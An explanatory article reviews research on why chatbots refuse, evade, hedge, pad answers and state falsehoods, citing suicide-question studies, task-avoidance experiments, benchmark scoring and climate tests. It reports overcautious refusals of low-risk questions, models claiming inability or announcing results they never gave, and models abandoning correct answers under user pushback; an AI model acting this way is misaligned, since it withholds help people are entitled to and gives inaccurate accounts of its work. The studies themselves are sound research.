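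The reason a chatbot gives for refusing is weak evidence of why it refused. A model trained under a company's weapons policy will probably say that weapons are dangerous, without mentioning the policy. The reasons also vary between models in ways that have little to do with the request. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave a moral reason in 92%. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of refusals, but those released in early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer.

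### Questions about suicide

Researchers have compared chatbots' answers about self-harm with the judgment of professionals. *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study led by Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization. McBain's team wrote 30 questions, and 13 psychiatrists and psychologists rated how likely a direct answer to each was to help someone harm themselves. The team asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times, which produced 9,000 replies. Two researchers then recorded whether the chatbot gave specific information in each reply or deflected, generalized or refused.

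ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all declined every question about suicide in the "very high" risk category. ChatGPT and Claude answered every "very low" risk question directly, but Gemini gave direct answers only 25% of the time. Gemini would not say, for example, which state has the highest suicide rate, according to Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025).

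The chatbots did worse between these extremes. ChatGPT directly answered 78% of high-risk questions and 73% of low-risk ones. Claude directly answered 69% of the high-risk questions and Gemini 20%. McBain's team suggests that a chatbot may sometimes react to a word such as "firearm" rather than to the meaning of the question, which could explain some of the inconsistency.

The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* identifies these models, which date from late 2024, as ChatGPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) put the same 30 questions to three versions of GPT-5 and to Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

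| Clinicians' risk rating | Direct answers, ChatGPT in 2024 | GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Low | 73% | 89–93% | 27% |
| High | 78% | 34–79% | 0% |
| Very high | 0% | 0–14% | 0% |

The GPT-5 models were less evasive than the 2024 model on low-risk questions. GPT-5 answered 34% of high-risk questions directly, GPT-5.1 answered 79% and GPT-5.2 answered 56%, so there was no steady trend. GPT-5.1 also answered one very-high-risk question directly 81% of the time. The models ran without any instructions from a company's app, so the results reflect training more than the filters or rules of a finished product.

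Stamatis and colleagues consider Ash's answers better matched to the risk, but their figures support this only for the highest-risk questions. Ash gave direct answers to 5% of the questions clinicians considered safest, a smaller share than for low-risk (27%) or medium-risk (18%) questions. A chatbot for people in distress may have good reason to ask why someone wants a suicide statistic, but that reply is still evasive if the user only wanted the statistic.

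The argument for caution is that a person who doesn't get a statistic can look it up, while a direct answer about suicide methods could contribute to a death. The chatbot usually can't verify who is asking, and a student and a person in danger may use the same words. On the day McBain's study appeared, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT was responsible. In 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide, new study finds*, McBain calls Raine's experiences consistent with the problems in the paper. Stamatis and colleagues ran a separate test with prompts about self-harm, in which 29% of GPT-5.2's replies and 12% of GPT-5's contained harmful content, compared with 0.4% of Ash's.

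Cautious non-answers can also hurt people in danger. The 2024 version of ChatGPT often failed to answer directly when asked for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. When it referred users to a hotline, it consistently gave an outdated number. Li and colleagues found that about 40% of refusals on suicide and self-harm presented the request as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude. They worry that this could add to a distressed user's shame, but they didn't test how users react. Bai and colleagues treat evasion as a problem because it makes the model less transparent and less helpful, though they accept that it can be a virtue in some contexts.

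Much of this disagreement would disappear if chatbots were better at telling low-risk questions from high-risk ones. By the clinicians' ratings, the 2024 ChatGPT would have been both safer and less evasive if it had answered more low-risk questions and fewer high-risk ones. GPT-5 moved in that direction, directly answering all the very-low-risk questions and none of the very-high-risk ones. This shows that a model can refuse the most dangerous requests without avoiding the whole topic. People would still disagree about questions in the middle of the scale, as clinicians themselves may. The panel was small, and another group might have rated the questions differently. The study also used single questions, whereas in a real conversation earlier messages may show that someone is in danger.

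### Evasion on low-risk questions

Chatbots also avoid questions that have little to do with safety. Jordan asked nine models for a single pick on each of 60 matters of opinion, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about problems it has known about for years. GPT-5.6 Sol gave one 58.8% of the time, compared with 29.3% for Opus 5, 24.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

Jordan had selected questions that Opus 5 refused at least once in four attempts, so models probably answer ordinary opinion questions much more often. Many of the refusals may have been reasonable. Two AI coders read one refusal by Opus 5 for each question, and in 53 of the 60 cases both concluded that the model had declined because it would only be guessing. If it had no basis for a choice, it was right to decline, and few people would have good grounds for naming the most complacent advertising agency.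 The large differences between models are harder to defend, because the models probably don't differ that much in what they know about advertising agencies.

An earlier exchange can make a model more evasive. When Jordan first asked an ordinary factual question on the same topic, such as which services advertising agencies offer, all nine models became less likely to give an opinion. The average drop was about 18 percentage points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of giving an opinion fell from 24.7% to 0.7%. The effect did not appear with prompts from the public over-refusal collections, so it may be limited to opinion questions like these.

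Conversation also makes models worse at practical questions with a definite answer. Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026), in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, gave eight models the same travel problems in two forms. In the first, a single prompt contained the data and the question. In the second, the model acted as a travel assistant for Cambridge, with tools for searching and booking, and the question came at the end of a conversation that contained the same data. Most models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 with the single prompt, and all of them did substantially worse in conversation.

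One reason was what the researchers call task avoidance, which they observed in three forms.

- **Claimed inability.** Gemini 2.5 Flash replied that it was unable to calculate the distance between a hotel and a restaurant. It had the coordinates of both, and the calculation requires only Pythagoras' theorem.
- **Needless questions.** Asked for the shortest walking route from a hotel, DeepSeek V3.2 wanted to know which hotel the user was staying at, although the conversation already contained this information.
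- **Empty confirmation.** Qwen3 30B announced that it had successfully calculated the total cost of some train tickets, but didn't give the total.

These are unusually clear examples of evasion because the researchers looked only at problems that the same model had solved in the isolated form. It is often hard to show that a model could have answered a question it avoided. The questions were also harmless, and no safety filter or company policy obviously explains why the model avoided them.

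The researchers changed one part of the setup at a time to find out what caused the lower scores. Merging the conversation into a single message raised scores, and adding a few turns of conversation to the isolated problems lowered them. Removing the tools often raised scores too. A model with tools for searching and booking, but none for measuring distances, may be more inclined to treat measuring as something it can't do, though the experiment doesn't establish this. Telling the models that they were friendly travel assistants lowered scores for about half of them, perhaps because the role encouraged shorter replies with less working out. Telling the models to take more time when a question required reasoning helped only some of them, and even then a large gap remained.

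Kartáč and colleagues give examples of task avoidance but don't report how often it happened, and the lower scores reflect plain mistakes as well as avoidance. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Mistral Small rarely avoided a task, and more often got the answer wrong by taking a shortcut. The researchers didn't test reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. Those models would probably do better, but their answers would be slower and more expensive.

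## Why are answers vague when a specific one is wanted?

Early neural chatbots gave vague answers because they picked the most probable reply, and the most probable reply to almost any message is one that would also suit many others. Current models rarely use such stock replies. When they are vague, they more often hedge, pad the answer, or list every option without choosing one.

### Replies that fit any question

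In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), Li, Galley and colleagues trained a model on film subtitles. For the question "How old are you?", the model ranked "I don't know" first and "Twenty-five" far lower. Four stock phrases, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of its replies on the subtitle test, although only 0.45% of its training sentences contained "I don't know".

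A vague reply can be more probable than any specific one because the specific replies split the probability among them. Suppose 5% of people who are asked their age say "I don't know", and the other 95% give one of 60 ages, each equally often. Each age then has a probability of about 1.6%, so "I don't know" is the most probable single reply, even though most people gave their age.

Li and colleagues corrected for this by choosing the reply with the highest value of

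log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

where S is the user's message and T is a possible reply. The first term measures how probable the reply is after this particular message. The second measures how probable it is in general, whatever the message, and λ sets how heavily to penalize replies that are common everywhere. The table works this through for two invented replies, using natural logarithms.

| | Generic reply | Specific reply |
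|---|---|---|
| Probability after this message | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Probability in general | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Score with λ = 0 | −3.9 | −5.3 |
| Score with λ = 0.5 | −1.6 | −0.7 |
| Score with λ = 1 | 0.7 | 3.9 |

Without the penalty, the generic reply scores higher because it is four times as probable as the specific one. With λ = 1, the score depends on how much the message raises a reply's probability. The message makes the generic reply twice as probable as usual and the specific one 50 times as probable, so the specific reply scores higher. In this example, it does so whenever λ is above about 0.3.

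Because fluent wording is also probable in general, the penalty tended to make the model choose ungrammatical replies. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by penalizing only the first few words, which largely determine the rest of the sentence. They also tried a second version, which generates a list of ordinary candidate replies and favours those that make the user's message easiest to predict. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains that "I don't know" can follow any question, so it is nearly useless for guessing which question came before it.

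The first version more than tripled the variety of words in the subtitle model's replies. In a test on Twitter conversations, human judges preferred the second version to the uncorrected model by a modest margin, though they had been told to favour specific replies.

More specific replies weren't necessarily truer. The corrected model's candidates for "How old are you?" included "Twenty-eight", "Twenty-four" and "Long". A chatbot has no age in the ordinary sense, so "I don't know" was arguably a better answer than these. The formula favors replies that closely fit the message, and an invented detail can fit as closely as a real one.

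### Scoring specificity separately from sense

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) presented Meena, a Google chatbot, and a scoring method that penalizes generic replies. Crowdworkers judged whether a reply made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to that context. "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would suit dozens of other remarks, while a reply that mentions Roger Federer is.

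The researchers built GenericBot to show why the second question was necessary. It answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowdworkers found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a real chatbot of the time. But none of GenericBot's replies were specific, while 39% of DialoGPT's were. InstructGPT's habit of saying it had heard nothing lately showed that a truthfulness score can also favor vague replies.

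People are not always specific either. In the same tests, 94–97% of human replies made sense but only 69–75% were specific, so 100% specificity would be an odd target for small talk. Crowdworkers also agreed less often on whether a reply was specific (66%) than on whether it made sense (76%).

Adiwardana and colleagues found that their models became more specific as they got better at predicting text, which probably explains much of the decline of stock replies since then. The researchers also stopped searching for the most probable reply overall, and instead had their chatbot, Meena, generate 20 replies at random, in proportion to their probability, and keep the most probable of those. Asked why it liked the ocean, the model produced variations on "I don't like the ocean, I love it" when they used the search. Random sampling gave more varied answers, including a far more specific one with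 an invented life story about snorkeling and moving to Hawaii to study marine biology.

*LaMDA* (2022), the paper on a later Google chatbot, kept the two scores but found them insufficient for better models. Under its rules, "Me too" scores 0 for specificity as a reply to "I love Eurovision", while "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" scores 1, although it adds hardly anything. In another example, a user asks how to throw a ball and is told to pick it up first and then throw it. This reply is sensible and specific to the question, but useless. Google therefore added a third score, interestingness, for replies that are witty, insightful or likely to arouse curiosity.

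A reply can be interesting without giving the information someone asked for. Suppose an adult asks whether they can renew a passport that expired last month. A chatbot might reply that they may be able to, depending on their circumstances. It might put the answer in the fifth paragraph, after a history of passport types. Or it might set out the rules for adults, children and people living abroad without saying which apply. All three replies are about passports and would pass Meena's test, but they are too vague for a user who wanted a yes or no.

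### How training can reward hedges

In preference training, developers often use a language model as the judge, since it can compare far more replies than people can. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges reward cautious wording for its own sake. The researchers reworded 96 replies from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model that answers questions about images. They changed phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be" and added openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image", but kept the underlying claims the same.

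Three judges (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5) all scored the edited replies higher. Their average scores rose by 0.17 to 0.20 points, from starting averages of 2.1 to 2.4. They also flagged one to three fewer of the 96 replies for invented content, a change too small to mean much.

The same preference showed up in a set of training data in which AI judges had compared replies. The preferred replies contained 1.48 times as many hedging phrases as the rejected ones. After training on these comparisons, LLaVA hedged 2.3 times as often as before and used "seems to be" 4.1 times as often.

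The researchers added both hedges and stock openings, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The judges' leniency also has some justification, because if a picture contains no dog, "there appears to be a dog" is a weaker false claim than "there is a dog". But if the hedged version also scores higher when a dog is clearly visible, the model learns to hedge even when the answer is clear.

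Other kinds of preference training may make chatbots hedge less. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) cites earlier evidence that reward models tend to favour high confidence. How much a chatbot hedges therefore depends partly on who or what rated its replies, and may have little to do with how often it is wrong.

### Do hedges mark the wrong answers?

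Hedges would be useful warnings if chatbots hedged mainly when they were likely to be wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was true of five models whose weights anyone can download: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next and Nemotron 3 Super. They gave each model 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one that left out whom or what the question was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They didn't ask the models to express uncertainty, so any hedges were spontaneous.

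When a question was incomplete, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time, and otherwise attempted an answer. The error rate among attempted answers was 52.0% for incomplete questions, compared with 39.1% for complete ones.

Most wrong answers (75.3%) contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might", with a range from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron. Hedges were more common in wrong answers (24.7%) than in correct ones (11.1%). Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, but unhedged answers were still wrong 40.2% of the time. By the measures used for filters above, hedging detected errors with a precision of 64% and a recall of about 25%.

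The researchers summarize this with a measure called AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less certain than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. A perfect signal scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. The score here was 0.56. By the rates above, only the wrong answer is hedged in about 22% of such pairs, and only the correct one in about 8%. The other 70% are ties, because both answers are hedged or neither is. Adding half of the 70% to the 22% gives 0.57, close to the published figure, which is based on three levels of certainty instead of two.

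The incomplete questions are the more revealing test, because answering one requires guessing what the user means. Wrong answers to incomplete questions contained hedges only slightly more often than wrong answers to complete ones (27.3% against 22.3%), and the difference could be due to chance. Only 5.7% of all answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption. An answer that begins "If you mean Geronimo" would have been more useful than a guess with or without "possibly" in it.

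These results depend on some debatable definitions. The category without hedges included answers with "likely" or "generally", as well as plain statements, so some of the 75.3% expressed a little doubt. The two raters agreed only moderately on the wording at first, but agreed completely after re-reading the definitions and scoring it again. They had also labeled nearly all the requests for clarification as attempted answers, mostly wrong ones, until an audit corrected this. The models had instructions to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedges, and the reasoning models ran at their lowest setting.

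Models express uncertainty better when asked to. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 a list of uncertainty phrases to use in their answers. They converted each phrase to a number based on what people understand by it, and checked whether the numbers predicted which answers were right. The AUROC was clearly above 0.5, the level of chance, in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. It was below 0.5 for GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where right answers tended to have less confident wording than wrong ones. Both models are older than most of those in *Wrong with Confidence*, so better models are unlikely to explain the difference. Spontaneous hedges may be weak signals because nothing prompts a model to use them consistently.

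### What a chatbot means by "likely"

Even an appropriate hedge can mislead if the reader takes it to mean a different probability. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared the percentages that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 assigned to 17 expressions, such as "probable" and "little chance", with the results of a survey of 123 people. GPT-4's answers differed from people's for 12 of the 17. The median gap for "likely" was 15 percentage points, but there was no gap for "highly likely", "almost certain" or "about even". *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for 80% and a reader who takes it to mean about 65%.

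Newer models seem to interpret expressions of probability more like people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 such expressions and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave somewhat higher percentages for most of them. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. The human average for this word is a poor guide because some people take it to mean close to 0% and others close to 50%. This study and the earlier one used different human data, so they don't show exactly how much models have improved.

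Both studies mainly measure how a model defines a word, which may differ from how it uses the word. A model could define "likely" as 70% and still attach it to answers that are right only half the time. Duan and colleagues address this with a method that uses a model's past answers to calculate how often each phrase accompanied a correct answer. A developer could use these rates to translate a chatbot's "likely" into a percentage, but someone reading the reply doesn't have them.

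Readers don't take expressions of confidence as exact percentages. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages to read answers with different expressions of confidence and give a lower and an upper limit for how confident the model seemed. The English speakers' ranges were about 23 percentage points wide on average. Japanese speakers interpreted strong expressions of certainty as weaker than speakers of most other languages did, so a literal translation can change how sure an answer sounds.

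A stated percentage would be clearer to the reader than a verbal expression of confidence, but it may be less reliable. In multiple-choice tests, Terranova and colleagues compared several signs of confidence by their calibration, meaning how well they match accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time. The probabilities that the models computed internally for each option were the best calibrated, followed by how consistently they gave the same answer, then their verbal expressions of confidence, and finally the percentages they stated. The models' internal probabilities therefore reflected their uncertainty better than their wording did.

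### Long answers about government services

It is easier to count padding than to interpret hedging. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) compared chatbot answers with official information about British public services. Working for the Open Data Institute, a research organization in London, they used a language model to write 22,066 questions with reference answers from government web pages. Each question came from an imagined person with a particular age, income and region. The researchers tested seven models on 7,355 of the questions and four OpenAI models on a sample of 500.

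They used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to split every answer into claims, and defined verbosity as the number of claims in the chatbot's answer minus the number in the reference. They also scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how well its claims matched the reference facts. In a second round, they showed the models three sample answers in the concise style of the government website.

| Model | Extra claims | Extra claims after samples | Score | Score after samples |
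|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.6 | 15.9 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 14.2 | 12.5 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 14.0 | 15.1 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11.8 | 10.2 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4 | 5.0 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 7.5 | 7.7 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7 | 5.7 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6.6 | 7.3 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
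| Kimi K2 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.4 | 4.8 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Every model made more claims than the reference answer, and the most verbose, Claude Haiku 4.5, also had the highest score in the first round. The samples made six models less verbose, and five of them then scored lower. This suggests that cutting an answer can remove useful parts along with the padding, but some of the changes are very small. The scoring also somewhat favours length, since a longer answer has more chances to cover the reference facts.

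Much of the extra material may have been repetition. Given how the score works, Haiku could score 0.87 only if the judge found at least three quarters of its claims in the much shorter reference answers. So either Haiku restated the same facts several times or the judge was lenient. Majithia and colleagues say Haiku's longest answers contained tables and repeated or loosely related information.

The benchmark also gives a rough count of clearly vague answers. Its abstention category includes replies that give general information when the user asked for specific details, and no model exceeded 1.6% in either round. The true share could be higher, because the classifier recorded an abstention only when it was very confident, and a recommendation to consult an expert didn't count. Still, the models seldom failed to give specifics. Users more often had trouble finding them, and Computer Weekly's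 *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that long replies often buried key facts.

The length of an answer also depends on who the user claims to be. In a separate part of *Wrong with Confidence*, the same five models answered 50 medical questions with and without a line identifying the user. Answers were about 45% longer when the user claimed to be a patient, a physician or a researcher than when the user gave no identity. On a set of safety questions, users who claimed expertise received as many warnings as others. That may be sensible, because the chatbot can't verify the claim, but real physicians get warnings they don't need.

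### When a less precise answer is honest

A less precise answer avoids false precision when the model lacks more specific information. Suppose a model is 95% confident that a bridge opened in the 1930s, but only 40% confident that it opened in 1934. "In the 1930s" is a good answer, and "in the 1930s, possibly 1934" is better because it also includes the less certain information. If the model is 95% confident of 1934, "in the 1930s" is still accurate but leaves out the year the user asked for.

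How precise an answer should be also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. In the Open Data Institute's test, Llama 3.1 8B answered that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. This specific answer was wrong and could have led to needless expense and stress. A general answer with a pointer to the official page would have been safer. The Open Data Institute goes further, arguing in its summary that on public services "no advice is better than bad advice". The argument is weaker for a pub quiz, where a wrong guess does little harm.

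A hedge can also be precise. A user who reads "it depends on whether you were married when the child was born" knows what to check. "It depends on your circumstances" is vague if the model could have named the circumstances that matter.

A user can't tell from a single vague answer whether the model could have been more specific, but researchers can test this with follow-up questions. Kartáč and colleagues could identify avoided tasks because the same models had solved those problems in isolation, and a similar comparison would work for vagueness. A tester could ask "In which year?" after each answer that gives only a decade. If the years are nearly always right, the first answers left out information the model had, but if only half are right, the decades better reflected what the model could answer reliably.

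## Why do chatbots state falsehoods confidently?

Chatbots state falsehoods partly because pretraining rewards plausible text whether or not the model has the facts. Later training doesn't fully correct this, probably in part because most tests of language models give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this argument in detail in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A chatbot with web search has more facts, but it can still misread a source or give up a correct answer when the user objects.

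Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Judging statements and generating them

The argument begins with judging whether a statement is valid, which seems easier than writing. Suppose half the statements in a test are valid ones from the training text and half are false ones picked at random. A language model can take this test without further training because it assigns a probability to every possible statement. The model counts as labeling a statement valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements.

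Kalai and colleagues prove that

rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of wrong labels − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The term |V|/|E| is usually small, since there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, compares the training text with the model's own output. It is the difference between the shares of the two that lie above the threshold.

The proof considers the two ways a label can be wrong. If the model labels a false statement valid, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes generate it. If the model labels a valid statement false, it gives that statement too little probability, and when δ is small, the missing probability must go to other statements below this threshold, most of which are false.

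If a model has learned nothing about a person, it gives each of the 365 possible birthdays a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date false, including the right one. It gets the valid half of the test wrong and the false half right, for an error rate of 50%, the same as random guessing. Since δ is zero here, the formula shows that at least 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%, of the birthdays it generates for this person are false. The actual rate is 364 out of 365, also 99.7%.

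Where text follows a pattern, as spelling does, judging is easy and the formula allows a very low error rate. Some patterns are hard only for particular models. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. It processes tokens, which can contain several letters, so it does not process the spelling directly. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted one. Better models remove errors of this kind, but they cannot work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning.

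A model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but its output would look nothing like the training text, so δ would be large. Pretraining works against a large δ, because the model could then predict text better just by scaling all the probabilities above the threshold by the same factor. False statements are therefore a normal result of pretraining, but not every system has to make them. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers from a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else.

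### Facts that appear once in the training text

Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears in many documents. Other people's birthdays may appear in a single obituary or nowhere at all, and no pattern links a name to a date. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts a model is missing by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training data, a method that goes back to Alan Turing.

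Suppose a sample of text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. By Turing's method, the chance that the next statement is about someone new is about 20%. The more of the statements are about people who appear only once, the more people the sample has probably missed.

Kalai and colleagues prove that immediately after pretraining, a model should get at least roughly this share of such facts wrong, which is 20% in the example. The model may well remember the 200 birthdays it saw once. The proof concerns the birthdays it never saw, and uses the facts that appear once to estimate how many of those there are.

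The word "roughly" allows for correction terms that depend on the amount of training text. With a million training examples, the largest correction is about 12 percentage points, which would cancel out much of the 20%. With ten billion, it is below 0.2 points. The proof also assumes that all the training text is valid. Real training text contains mistakes and conspiracy theories that a model can repeat, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher.

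The theory explains false statements better than it explains their confident tone. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's dissertation, without web search, each gave a different title and year. None was right, though the titles looked real. One plausible reason for the confident tone is that people who write down a dissertation's title usually know it, so the training text contains few examples of someone expressing doubt about one.

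### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Developers can train a model after pretraining to say "I don't know", and to some extent they do, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage such answers. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

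If a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, a model that is 30% sure of an answer earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Over 100 such questions, guessing every time earns about 30 points and produces about 70 false answers. This marking also rewards false precision, because a model asked for a date can earn the point with "30 September" but not with "some time in autumn".

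Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in each question. The question would also instruct the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. If t is 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2, which doesn't match its formula.) A model that is 30% sure would then lose an average of 1.8 points by guessing (0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8).

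| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for a guess at 30% confidence | Average score for a guess at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong marking) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

With this penalty, a guess has a positive average score exactly when the model's confidence is above the threshold. Several exams have used similar deductions, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Unless the threshold is stated, the best policy depends on a penalty that the model has to guess.

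Researchers have built separate tests that penalize invented facts. Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more will help, because on all the other benchmarks a model that abstains when unsure will still score lower than an otherwise identical model that guesses. They want these penalties added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on.

### Objections to the theory

One difficulty is defining a fact. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala counts anything the source documents could contain as a fact, whether or not it is true. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore "hallucinate" whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a correct one. The 2025 paper avoids most of this problem by letting the errors be any chosen set of statements, including falsehoods, but it assumes that the training text contains none of these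 errors.

The theorems also apply most directly to models after pretraining, but the chatbots people use have had much more training. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Since the lower limit on errors depends on calibration, a finished chatbot could in principle make far fewer errors than the minimum for the pretrained model.

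For finished chatbots, the case therefore rests on the incentives created by tests. The survey of ten benchmarks shows what those tests reward, but not how much they influence training. The paper doesn't test that influence directly by training two copies of a model with different marking schemes and comparing their false statements. Other pressures could have the same effect, such as reward models that favor confident wording. A company can also reward abstention in its own training, whatever public benchmarks reward, but its model would then score lower than competitors' models that guess. Kalai and colleagues want to solve this problem.

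"Why Language Models Hallucinate" acknowledges that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are crude categories. Its framework counts a biography with one wrong date as an error, just like one that is entirely invented. The framework also leaves out questions whose meaning depends on something the user didn't mention. If someone asks about phones and means landlines, an accurate answer about mobile phones may still be wrong for that person.

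Search supplies many of the rare facts that pretraining misses, so a chatbot with search should make fewer errors about facts such as birthdays. But the argument about tests still applies, because right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing whenever the search fails to produce a clear answer. The chatbot's remaining errors also have other causes.

### Errors after a successful search

BlenderBot 3 described the Thunderbolt, a demolished ride, as still working, even though the passage it used reported the demolition. To avoid such errors, a chatbot has to work out what a source implies for the question, and current models are noticeably worse at this than at recalling textbook facts.

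UNESCO and University College London tested up to 33 models for *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report they presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the best models answered 88–96% of textbook-style climate questions correctly. When the researchers gave models evidence and asked whether it supported or contradicted a scientific claim, even the strongest were right only 71–77% of the time. A better search engine would not have helped, because the models already had the evidence.

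In a hypothetical example, a chatbot finds the right page 95% of the time and reads it correctly 80% of the time, so it gives an answer supported by the right page in 76% of cases. Perfect search would raise this only to 80%, so improving search brings limited gains once it works well. Reading accuracy also depends on the question, since reading a train timetable is easier than weighing climate evidence.

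A chatbot can also read a page correctly and repeat the page's mistakes. In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several models gave false information when asked about fake images and rumours circulating online. A Gemini model cited fake news articles as evidence. Some errors persisted after Full Fact had published corrections, so a reliable page on the web wasn't enough to prevent them.

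Citations only partly protect against false answers, because a model can invent citations too. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* measured what share of the references in chatbots' answers about rosacea, a skin condition, didn't exist. That share ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which reduced its opportunities to invent them but also left readers with fewer sources to check.

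### Correct answers abandoned when the user objects

A chatbot can also withdraw a correct answer when challenged. For the same climate report, the researchers disputed correct answers from 15 models. They began with simple disagreement, then claimed to be experts, and finally presented fabricated evidence. Every model withdrew some correct answers, and some models even endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

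EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when researchers objected to the models' answers. About 80% of the answers that changed did so at the first objection, before the researchers had claimed any expertise or offered any evidence. If the models gave up about a third of their correct answers in total, they gave up roughly a quarter of all their correct answers at the first objection.

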